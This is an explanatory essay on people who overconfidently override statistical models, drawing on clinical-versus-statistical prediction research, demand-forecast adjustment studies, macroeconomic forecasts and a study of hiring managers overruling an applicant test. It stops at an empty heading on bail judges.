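# Overconfidence in one's ability to improve on a model: evidence, causes and calibrated feedback

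## What does it mean to be overconfident about improving on a model?

An equation predicts that an applicant called Jones will do well in dental school. The dean's committee reads the same file, concludes that he will do poorly, and rejects him. The committee has overridden a model, presumably because its members thought their judgement was better than the equation's, at least for Jones. A planner who raises a computer's sales forecast also puts their own judgement ahead of a model's, and so does a judge who releases a defendant against the recommendation of a risk score.

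A person is overconfident about improving on a model if she overestimates how much her changes improve its output. This is a mistaken belief about relative skill, which is different from disliking algorithms. Someone who resents a formula can still admit that it predicts better than she does, and someone who is glad to have it and consults it on every case can still make its predictions worse each time she corrects them.

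In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) responded to professionals who said they used both formulas and judgement and saw no conflict between the two. They gave the example of an applicant named Jones, whom a school cannot both admit and reject. In most settings the two methods disagree on a sizeable share of cases, and in each of those cases the school, clinic or court has to choose between them.

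### Terms

A *model* is any procedure set in advance that turns data on a case into a prediction or recommendation. It can be a sum done on paper or a large machine-learning system. An *override* is a decision or forecast that differs from the model's output. When that output is a number, such as next month's sales, the override is called an *adjustment* and has a direction and a size.

*Value added* is the accuracy or payoff of the final decisions minus what the model alone would have achieved on the same cases. A committee whose students nearly all graduate has added nothing if the model would have picked the same students. The *override hit rate* is a narrower measure, the share of a person's overrides that turned out better than the model's recommendation.

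The usefulness of a person's confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so that claims a person holds with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is being more confident when right than when wrong. A person can have either without the other. Someone who reports 70% confidence on every case and is right in 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so her confidence doesn't help her decide when to override the model. If she instead reported 95% on cases where she is right 60% of the time, and 85% on cases where she is right 40% of the time, she would be badly calibrated but could still tell her better cases from her worse ones.

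Feedback can likewise mean two things. The committee gets *outcome feedback* when it learns how its students fared. It gets *performance feedback* when it learns how its last fifty overrides compared with the equation, or how often it was right when it felt sure.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for several distinct mistakes. Moore and Healy sorted the research into three categories in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking one did better than others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure of what one believes. Researchers usually test for it by asking people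 for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

All three can arise when people compare themselves with a model, but the consequences differ. Suppose a recruiter thinks she judged 80 of her last 100 candidates correctly, when the true number is 70. She overestimates her performance, whether or not a model exists. If a model gets only 60 right, she is still more accurate than it is, so her overestimate does not by itself make it wrong for her to override the model.

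Overplacement bears on the choice more directly. Moore and Healy measure it with a correction for real superiority, because a person who believes that she is better, and is better, has made no error:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other) − (actual own score − actual score of the other)

Overplacement can be measured against a model in the same way as against another person. The recruiter expects to get 80 cases right and the model to get 75, a lead of 5. In fact she gets 70 and the model gets 77, a deficit of 7. Her overplacement is 5 − (−7), or 12 cases, of which 10 come from overestimating herself and 2 from underestimating the model. Most of the error could easily come from misjudging the model instead. A recruiter who knows that she gets 70 right but thinks the model gets 60 overplaces herself by 17. All of that error is about the model, so training her to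 judge her own accuracy would not reduce it.

Grove and Meehl describe a form of overplacement in which a clinician never measures his own performance. He accepts that formulas generally do better than clinicians but says the studies don't apply to him. They reply with a hypothetical case in which researchers have run 20 studies with about five clinicians in each, and one or two of those 100 clinicians did better than the formula. To justify assuming that he belongs with those one or two, he would need a record of his own predictions, scored against the formula's. Without that record, the sensible starting assumption is that he is like the other 98.

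Overprecision can lead to a bad override even in someone who makes neither of the other mistakes. Suppose a planner expects to sell 1,000 units next month and is 90% sure that the figure will fall between 950 and 1,050. The model's forecast is 1,200, which looks wrong to her, so she replaces it with her own number. If her past errors warranted a range of 700 to 1,300, then the model's forecast was reasonable and she had much less reason to reject it. Being too sure about this month is enough to cause the mistake, even if she doesn't believe she is the better forecaster over the year.

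Overestimation and overprecision are hard to separate in two-choice tasks. About three quarters of the studies of overestimation ask people how confident they are in each answer. A study might ask whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely the person is to be right. Someone who is too sure of her answer is both overestimating her performance and being overprecise. To reduce this confusion, Moore and Healy ask people how they did over a whole set of questions. The same distinction applies to overrides. A committee may be overconfident when asked "How sure are you about Jones?" but not when asked "How many of your last 20 overrides were better than the equation?", or the reverse.

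Overestimation and overplacement can change in opposite directions as a task gets harder. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 short trivia quizzes each. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 out of 10 but thought they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. Yet people tend to believe they did worse than others on hard tasks and better than others on easy ones. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to people knowing their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Their guesses about themselves therefore stay close to what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others stay closer still.

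This pattern may not hold for a model. Predicting how a person will turn out is usually hard, so people who think about a model as a student thinks about a classmate should tend to rank themselves below it and leave its output alone. But the explanation assumes that people use their own experience of a task to guess how others found it. A recruiter who finds a candidate hard to judge may conclude that a formula cannot make the prediction at all, rather than that it will do somewhat better than she can. Moore and Healy compared people only with other people, so their experiment cannot show which conclusion people draw about a model.

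### Clinical and statistical prediction

The question goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts who weigh the facts of a case in their heads with equations and tables that combine the facts mechanically. Researchers had made such comparisons since at least 1928, when the sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois parolees would fare by counting how many of 21 factors were in each one's favour. His tally was slightly worse than three prison psychiatrists at predicting success on parole and much better at predicting failure. Meehl found about 20 comparisons of this kind. Grove and Meehl later reported that the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one, although the experts often had more information. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after reading a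 thick file on each student and interviewing them. An equation with two variables, an aptitude score and the high-school record, did about as well for women and better for men.

Grove and four colleagues later collected 136 studies, on matters from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy, and published the full meta-analysis in 2000. In Grove and Meehl's summary of it, the mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in eight. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as 60% versus 50% correct. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Meehl had nonetheless given defenders of judgement their most durable argument, the *broken-leg case*. An equation may give a very high probability that a regular cinema-goer will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, because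 the injury is decisive but too rare for the people who built the equation to have included it.

A broken leg is an extreme example of *private information*, meaning something relevant to the case that the person knows and the model does not use. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, suspected that private information explained some of the rare studies in which experts beat models. In one such study, an intensive-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories. Such an advantage may not last, because the model's builders can add what the doctor noticed. A later version of the system predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did.

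Much private information is also less decisive than it looks. At the University of Oregon, Dawes introduced a cut-off on grades and test scores for applicants to graduate school in psychology. He then secretly passed to the admissions committee any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. The committee rated none of them high enough to have a chance. For each of these applicants, there was one above the cut-off with a comparable strength. Someone who looks at one file alone can easily mistake a striking fact in it for a good reason to override the model.

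None of these contests quite tests an override. They compare an expert who judges every case with a model that judges every case, while a person using a model can leave most of its output alone. Grove and his colleagues even excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement and the model could not, since the clinicians might have skipped the hard cases. That was the right decision for a fair contest, but a good override depends on skill in choosing cases.

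In the studies Dawes and colleagues found where people saw a model's output and could try to improve on it, the people did worse than the model alone. In one, participants had to pick the winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Following that rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. Participants who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and those who knew a lot averaged fewer still, apparently because they used the rule less. Dawes and colleagues warn that there were few such studies.

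### The arithmetic of disagreement

Simple accounting connects the contest with the override. Suppose that a person and a model each give a yes-or-no answer on the same cases, and that a wrong yes costs as much as a wrong no. Where the two agree, they are right together or wrong together, so those cases cannot separate them. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of cases on which they disagree and *p* the person's hit rate on those cases. The model's hit rate there must be 1 − *p*. If *a* is the accuracy that they share on the cases where they agree, then

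person's accuracy = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dp*

model's accuracy = (1 − *d*)*a* + *d*(1 − *p*)

Subtract the second line from the first, and the agreed cases cancel:

person's accuracy − model's accuracy = *d*(2*p* − 1)

The result is positive only if *p* is above one half. So anyone who is less accurate overall than a model is wrong in most of her disagreements with it, however many there are. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which loan officers were 74% accurate in predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, against 82% for a statistical method. If both figures refer to the same firms, the officers as a group must have been wrong more often than right when they disagreed with the method. The identity assumes only two possible answers, because with three or more the person and the model can disagree and both be wrong. If one kind of error is worse than the other, counting correct predictions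 is not enough.

In an invented example with 100 cases, the model is right in 77 and the person, judging alone, is right in 70. They disagree on 25. The accuracy gap of −0.07 equals 0.25 × (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of disagreements in which the person is right. This gives *p* = 0.36, so the person is right in 9 of the 25 and the model in 16. The person is especially sure of herself in eight of the disagreements, and is right in five of those.

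| Cases | Number | Person right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model agree | 75 | 61 | 61 |
| They disagree, and the person is surest | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| They disagree, and the person is less sure | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| All cases | 100 | 70 | 77 |

If she overrides the model every time they disagree, the final decisions are her own, and 70 are correct. If she never overrides it, 77 are correct. If she overrides it only in the eight cases she is most sure about, she gains five correct decisions and loses three, so 79 are correct. The same formula gives her value added if *d* is replaced by the share of all cases that she overrides and *p* by her override hit rate: 0.08 × (2 × 0.625 − 1) = 0.02, or two cases in 100.

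A person who is less accurate than the model can therefore still add value if she chooses her cases well, so the 136 studies don't prove that nobody should ever change a model's output. If she had picked her eight overrides at random from the 25, she could have expected to get about three of them right, and the total would have dropped to about 75. If she had chosen perfectly, she would have overridden the model in exactly the nine cases where it was wrong and she was right, for a total of 86. Whether real people choose nearer to the top or the bottom of that range has to be tested by experiment.

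Discrimination lets her rank the disagreements by how likely she is to be right, and calibration lets her decide how far down the ranking to override the model. Suppose she reports 90% confidence in the eight cases and 70% in the other 17. Her true hit rates are 63% and 24%, so she is overconfident in both groups, but she ranks them in the right order. If she overrode the model only when her confidence was above 80%, she would still gain two cases. If she trusted her stated confidence, she would override the model in all 25 and lose seven.

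The same example also shows how a person who is well calibrated over all cases can be badly overconfident in the cases where she could override the model. Suppose she reports 70% confidence in each of the 100 cases. She is right in 70, so she would pass an ordinary calibration test. In the 75 cases where the model agrees with her, she is right in 61, or 81%, so she is underconfident by 11 points. In the 25 where it disagrees, she is right in 9, or 36%, so she is overconfident by 34 points. These errors cancel in the average, but only her confidence in the disagreements can affect whether she overrides the model. At 70% confidence, she should expect to be right in 17.5 of the 25 disagreements and wrong in 7.5, so that overriding the model gains ten cases on net. Overriding it actually loses seven.

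Her estimate of 70% was accurate before she saw the model's answer. Her mistake was to keep it afterwards. A contrary answer from a model that is right 77% of the time is evidence about the case. With these figures, it should have lowered her confidence from 70% to 36%, unless she knew something about the case that the model had not used.

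## Do human adjustments make statistical forecasts more accurate?

Companies that make or sell thousands of products forecast demand for each one, usually every week or month. A program produces the forecasts from past sales, and a planner then changes the ones she doubts, perhaps because the program leaves out a coming promotion. Once the actual sales are known, the company can compare them with both the program's forecast and the planner's, and so measure how much each adjustment helped or hurt accuracy. Admissions decisions are harder to check this way, because a school never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

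Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 of these forecasts from six studies in one framework. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (a tendency to forecast too high or too low) for only just over half of the products. Random changes would have done worse, because noise usually makes a forecast less accurate, so the planners must have had some useful information. Still, for nearly half of the products, the companies would have lost nothing by leaving the computer's forecast alone.

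The results vary widely between datasets. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a 2023 version of the analysis in which the figure for accuracy, apparently the share of products whose forecasts improved with adjustment, ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. A planner therefore can't infer much about her own company from the finding that adjustments help about half the time.

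The direction of an adjustment made a large difference. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, especially when they were large. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of private information. The planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. Fildes and Goodwin's 2024 talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, gave a large error in the previous forecast as one example of what prompts a change.

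### Upward and downward adjustments

An earlier study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), gives more detail on how this happens. It covers over 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. On average, adjustments increased accuracy in three of the four. The figures below come from a working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

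In each company, a program produced a forecast for the next period, mostly by exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to agree on the final forecast. The food company changed 92% of its forecasts. The retailer, which had far more products to review, changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

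The table gives each forecast's error as a percentage of actual sales. The researchers excluded the most extreme values from the averages. An adjustment is in the wrong direction if it raises the model's forecast when sales turn out below that forecast, or lowers it when sales turn out above.

| Adjustments | Number | Average error, model | Average error, final | Median error, model | Median error, final | Wrong direction |
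|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the average error. A minority of very bad adjustments caused most of the harm, so a planner could remember her upward adjustments as mostly sensible and still be making the company's forecasts worse overall.

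For the three manufacturers together, the gains from downward adjustments slightly outweighed the losses from upward ones. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the net improvement at 3.6 percentage points, which matches the table: 3,392 forecasts improved by 20.3 points on average and 4,013 worsened by 10.5. They add that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points. That appears to be the gain on the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about nine points, more than twice the actual improvement.

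Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward adjustments. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units and sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150. If a planner with no information raises the forecast to 150, the error rises from 100% to 200% when sales are 50 and falls from 33% to zero when they are 150. The average error rises by 33 percentage points. If she lowers the forecast to 50 instead, the average error falls by 33 points, although she knows just as little. Dividing by actual sales makes forecasts that are too high look worse than forecasts that are too low by the same number of units, so downward adjustments look better than they are.

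The last column of the table doesn't have this problem, and it also shows better results for downward adjustments. The gap is small at the manufacturers and very large at the retailer, where half of the upward adjustments went the wrong way. At the manufacturers, 43.3% of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction. That share should be low if planners had correctly expected a jump in sales but placed it a month too early.

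Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners adjusted a forecast upward by less than the median amount, sales exceeded the model's forecast 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger upward adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners save large changes for when they have good information, because their managers may notice if a large change goes wrong. They also suggest that many of the small changes were a way for planners to show that they were doing their job.

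Fildes and colleagues simulated a rule against the smallest half of adjustments and found that it did not generally improve accuracy. Large adjustments were better on average than small ones, but they also included the worst mistakes. The serious losses from upward adjustments came from large changes that overshot or went the wrong way, which the rule still allowed. The rule also removed many small downward adjustments that had been useful.

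These results also depend on the quality of the model. Adjustments are measured against whatever model the company uses, so a poor model makes its planners look more skilled. The companies' programs used methods well short of good practice, and nobody had tuned them properly. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have given a more accurate forecast than either the program or the planners. When the planners adjusted forecasts downward, they cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but that method would have cut it to 24.5%.

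### How to tell whether an adjustment was too large

A planner can be right that sales will beat the model's forecast and still make the forecast worse by adding too much. To test for this, take a set of her adjustments and call each one *A*, the final forecast minus the model's forecast. Call the model's error *e*, which is actual sales minus the model's forecast. If her adjustments were the right size, *e* should equal *A* on average. A regression of *e* on *A* without an intercept estimates how much of each adjustment sales bore out:

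*b* = sum of (*e* × *A*) ÷ sum of *A*²

A slope *b* of 1 means the adjustments were the right size overall. If *b* is above 1, they were too small, and if it is between 0 and 1, they were too large. A negative slope means the planner would have done better to adjust the forecast in the opposite direction.

The slope also determines whether the adjustments helped at all. The error that remains after an adjustment is *e* − *A*, and its average square is

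mean of (*e* − *A*)² = mean of *e*² − 2 × mean of (*e* × *A*) + mean of *A*²

The first term on the right is the model's own mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily. The mean of *e* × *A* is *b* times the mean of *A*², so

change in mean squared error = mean of *A*² × (1 − 2*b*)

This is negative, meaning the adjustments improve the forecasts, only if the slope *b* is above 0.5. When *b* is between 0.5 and 1, the planner improves on the model but would do better with smaller adjustments. When *b* is between 0 and 0.5, she has useful information but overreacts to it so much that the company would be better off without her adjustments.

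Suppose a planner adds 100 units to the forecast whenever a promotion is due, and in those months sales exceed the model's forecast by 40 units on average. Her slope is 40/100, or 0.4. The mean of *A*² is 10,000, so her adjustments raise the mean squared error by 10,000 × (1 − 0.8) = 2,000. If sales were exactly 40 units above the model's forecast every time, the squared error would rise from 40² = 1,600 to 60² = 3,600. Random variation around the 40 adds the same amount to both figures, so the increase is still 2,000.

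| Units added for each promotion | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −1,600 |
| 50 | −1,500 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 100 | +2,000 |

She is right that promotions raise sales and that the model misses the effect. The correct addition was 40 units, so any addition below 80 would have helped. If she had halved her usual figure, she would have got nearly all of the possible benefit without anyone having to estimate the correct number.

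Squaring gives the largest adjustments most of the influence, so one extreme case can determine the slope. If the model always forecasts too low, even uninformed upward adjustments will look worthwhile. Adding an intercept to the regression separates that constant error from the planner's response to particular events. A single slope can also hide differences between types of adjustment. The manufacturers' planners overreacted to good news about sales but gave bad news almost exactly the right weight, so applying one correction to all their adjustments would have made those for bad news less accurate.

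A slope calculated from past data is also useful only if it holds for later forecasts. Fildes and colleagues tested this by using the earlier part of their data to estimate how much weight to give the model's forecast and the planner's adjustment. They estimated the weights separately for each company and direction of adjustment, then applied them to later forecasts. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, this correction cut the average error from 42.5% to 32.9%, about the same on this measure as the model alone (32.3%). For the retailer's upward adjustments, it cut the error from 47.7% to 27.4%, below the model's 30.3%. The 2025 study by Fildes and colleagues also found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts made them more accurate.

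### The weight that experts give to their own forecasts

Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee studied a drug company whose head office in the Netherlands sent computer forecasts to local managers in 35 countries. The program was better than those in the four-company study because it tried a range of models each month and chose one by its recent performance. The managers, about 50 in all, then issued their own forecasts. In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, Franses and Legerstee (2010) concluded that the managers' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. ("SKU" stands for stock keeping unit, a single product line.) Their tests showed that this was because the managers put too much weight on their own contribution. In an earlier paper, *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast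 quality?*, Franses and Legerstee (2007) had found that forecasts were about equally good with or without the expert, but they had also found strong evidence of the same overweighting.

In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) compared experts' adjusted forecasts with the model's at different distances into the future. The adjusted forecasts were less accurate at every distance. The experts gave their own adjustments too much weight, especially at the distance most relevant to managers, and reducing that weight made the forecasts more accurate.

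That last result suggests that the managers knew something useful, because the best weight for their changes would have been zero if the changes had been worthless. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, found that a weighted combination of the two forecasts was usually more accurate than either. The experts whose forecasts received the most weight were more experienced and departed only modestly from the model. These results are what one would expect from experts like the planner with a slope of 0.4, whose changes do harm at full size but would help if shrunk.

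It is less clear what the managers knew. They departed from the model in about 90% of cases, which is a lot if they were responding to unusual events. Franses and Legerstee (2009) showed in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* that the adjustments were also largely predictable, and that a manager's earlier adjustments counted about three times as much as the model's past errors in predicting the next one. Adjustments made in response to news, such as a strike or a new tax law, should be hard to predict from last month's adjustment, so much of the adjusting looks like habit.

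Some of the managers may not have been adjusting the model's forecasts at all. Of the 42 who answered a survey described in Franses and Legerstee (2011), *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, only 20 said they used the model's forecast as an input. The other 22 made their own forecasts and tended to believe that the model persistently missed important variables. Franses and Legerstee (2013), *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, tested something close to this belief by adding the experts' past knowledge to the models as extra variables. On average, that knowledge did not correspond to anything the models systematically left out.

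The survey may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about the size of adjustments. The four-company study found that large adjustments helped more than small ones, but the 2011 paper on what drives forecast quality found that experts whose forecasts stayed close to the model's made smaller errors. In the four companies, planners started from the model's forecast, so a large change probably meant that they had heard about something specific. At the drug company, a large gap could mean that the manager had ignored the model, or just that the product was hard to predict, since erratic sales make forecasts differ more and make all of them less accurate.

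### Where adjustments add value

Macroeconomists have a better record. McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reported in 1990 on four prominent American forecasters who had given him their published forecasts and their models' unadjusted forecasts. Adjustments improved 62% of 841 forecasts made one quarter ahead. McNees also compared each forecaster's typical error on each economic variable with and without adjustments, using a measure based on squared errors, which gives large errors more weight. Adjustments reduced this error in 54 of 71 comparisons, so occasional large mistakes did not usually cancel out the more frequent improvements.

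Adjustments helped most where the forecasters had fresh data. They improved 90% of the forecasts for short-term interest rates, which anyone could look up during the quarter while the models used only quarterly figures. They improved just 36% of the forecasts for imports, on which there was little reliable current data, and 55% of those for real gross national product. There were exceptions, such as corporate profits, where adjustments helped even though the data arrived late. But the economists' advantage seems to have come mostly from figures released after the models' data ended. A model that used monthly data could have removed part of that advantage. The record covers only about three years in the late 1980s.

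Even these forecasters, taken together, adjusted too much. McNees found that 26% of the adjustments one quarter ahead were in the wrong direction, 17% overshot but still helped, and 11% overshot so far that they did harm. In all, a smaller adjustment (or none) would have been better in 54% of cases. This is weaker evidence of overadjustment than it seems, because someone whose adjustments were exactly the right size on average would still find, in hindsight, that about half of them had been too large. The regression described above, which McNees ran for each forecaster and variable, gives better evidence. Of the slopes that differed from 1 by a fairly lenient statistical standard, 32 were below 1 and 13 were above. Two of the four forecasters accounted for most of the tendency to overadjust, and the other two showed no clear tendency either way.

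People can be overconfident and still improve on a model. The macroeconomists generally had slopes high enough for their adjustments to help, and could have helped more by trusting themselves less. The drug company's managers also overweighted their own views, but their model was harder to improve on and they had less information to add, so the net effect of their changes was usually to leave accuracy the same or reduce it.

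A more accurate forecast is not always more profitable, since a small error on an expensive product can cost more than a large error on a cheap one. The effect of adjustments on profit is also harder to measure, because sales figures show how accurate the discarded forecast was but not how much profit the company would have made by following it. Measuring that effect takes an experiment. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran one at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

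The merchants' overrides increased profit on products whose sales were still growing and reduced it on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history and its past sales are a poor guide to its future, so a merchant who talks to mechanics or follows which cars are on the road may know things that the data don't include. The merchant has less to add when a part has 15 years of sales data. Giving merchants the final say only on growing products would have kept the benefit and avoided most of the loss, at least at this retailer.

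### Overconfidence and other motives

A planner may forecast too high because she is trying to do something other than predict sales, not because she overrates her judgement. At the retailer in the four-company study, whose upward adjustments looked so bad, Fildes and Goodwin found that planners were often estimating how much stock the shops should hold so that they would rarely run out. If the program forecast demand of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 as her forecast because that many would cover all but the most extreme demand. The figure was a bad prediction of sales, but she may never have believed it was the most likely one.

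The retailer still had a problem, because other managers could take the number as a prediction, and nobody had worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for. The planners would have needed separate boxes on the screen for expected sales and stock. Showing them how often the model had been more accurate would not have fixed the problem, because it lay in how the number was defined.

Company politics can have a similar effect. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1994 study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought that internal politics influenced their forecasts. The drug company in their own study preferred to forecast too high. A planner who is blamed for shortages but not for surplus stock has a good reason to forecast too high, even if she isn't overconfident in her skill.

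People also pad forecasts without meaning to. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier laboratory experiments in which forecasts were influenced by the company's service level, its target for how often it should avoid running out of stock. This happened even though the experimenters had told forecasters to give the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. In their own 2024 study of 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target raised forecasts more when a promotion was coming. Forecasters who do this are letting a target meant for a different decision affect their forecast, without being told to and without necessarily overrating themselves.

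The direction of the errors helps somewhat to tell these explanations apart. A planner who overrates her own information should forecast too high after good news and too low after bad news. A planner who pads for safety or is optimistic about sales should forecast too high. At the three manufacturers, the final forecast was too high after 66% of upward adjustments and after 46% of downward ones. That looks more like optimism or padding than general overconfidence in one's own information. The macroeconomists are a better case for overconfidence because they had no inventory to maintain, though McNees allows that forecasters may sometimes have had aims other than accuracy.

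Adjustments for promotions aren't always too optimistic either. In an experiment reported in *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015), participants adjusted a computer's forecast for a coming promotion, using sales histories and written comments like those a planner would receive. They consistently underestimated the promotion's effect. Yet the same paper cites a manufacturer of household products whose large adjustments for promotions made its forecasts much less accurate. The results may differ because the participants had no sales department pressing them to raise the forecast, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

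The most direct evidence of overconfidence in these companies comes from Fildes and Goodwin, who interviewed the planners and watched their review meetings. They concluded that people readily explained every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones, and were too confident that their changes would help. This informed impression is probably right, but they did not compare what planners expected with what they achieved. The forecast records don't show what planners expected either, because a planner who is certain of a large improvement may enter the same number as one who thinks the change is barely worth making.

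## Do overrides improve decisions in hiring, courts and medicine?

Unlike a planner, a judge often can't check an override against later results. If she detains a defendant whose risk score supported release, nobody will know whether he would have missed his court date. Schools have the same problem with rejected applicants, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

### The selective-labels problem

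Overrides are hard to evaluate when the decision itself determines whether an outcome is recorded. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*, where a "label" is the outcome that would show whether a decision was right. In a bail court, the algorithm and the judge can each favor release or detention, which gives four combinations. Only the two in which the judge releases the defendant produce a label.

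| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Conduct on release |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Observed |
| Release | Detain (harsh override) | Never observed |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | Observed |
| Detain | Detain | Never observed |

Lenient overrides are hard to assess even though their outcomes are known. Suppose 30% of the defendants whom a judge releases against the algorithm's recommendation miss court or commit a crime, compared with 15% of those she releases in line with it. The higher rate doesn't show that her overrides were bad, because the algorithm had already classed those defendants as high-risk. If 45% of all high-risk defendants would have missed court or committed a crime had they all been released, she picked out the safer ones. To work out that 45%, a researcher needs to know how the high-risk defendants she kept in jail would have behaved.

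Courts sometimes assign cases to judges at random, which provides a way round the problem. Strict and lenient judges then see the same mix of defendants, so the lenient judges' results are evidence about the people the strict judges detained. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, 12% of those released misbehave when judges release 80%, and 13% do when judges release 90%. Extending a straight line through those two points to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, the estimated misconduct rate if the court released everyone below that score, as an algorithm would. The estimate is more reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone, because the line then doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

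Companies sometimes hire applicants they first passed over, and how these hires perform gives some indication of how other rejected applicants would have done. In medicine, researchers can have experts settle the diagnosis for each of a set of old cases, then test other doctors on the same cases.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that gave applicants an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. The firms encouraged recruiting managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training, so the researchers used time in the job as their main measure of a good hire.

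Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, even though managers were free to ignore it. The researchers asked whether managers who more often overruled the test made better hires. Within each applicant pool, they counted an exception for every pair in which the manager hired the lower-scoring applicant and not the higher-scoring one, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow leaves two greens unhired, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is one third. The average exception rate across almost 3,700 applicant pools was 22%.

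Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers, the opposite of what we would expect if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at a location one standard deviation above average.

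To fill in some of the missing outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over in one month but who started work in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences were clearer when reds had been hired first, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than those reds and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. These late hires may not be typical of everyone the managers rejected, but they are the ones who can be compared directly.

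The researchers could not see job offers, which is the largest gap in the data. A manager who offered a job to every green applicant, was refused by all of them and then hired a yellow would appear to have overruled the test. However, the result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. The firms also did not assign exception rates at random. The study compares managers who overruled the test often with managers who did so less, so it shows that frequent exceptions were associated with worse results, but not that every exception was a mistake.

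It is also unclear how much of the harm came from overconfidence. Hoffman and colleagues describe the managers as "biased or mistaken", and their method can't distinguish the two. A manager who overrates what she learns from an interview and a manager who prefers candidates who share her hobbies would look the same in their data.

### Bail judges

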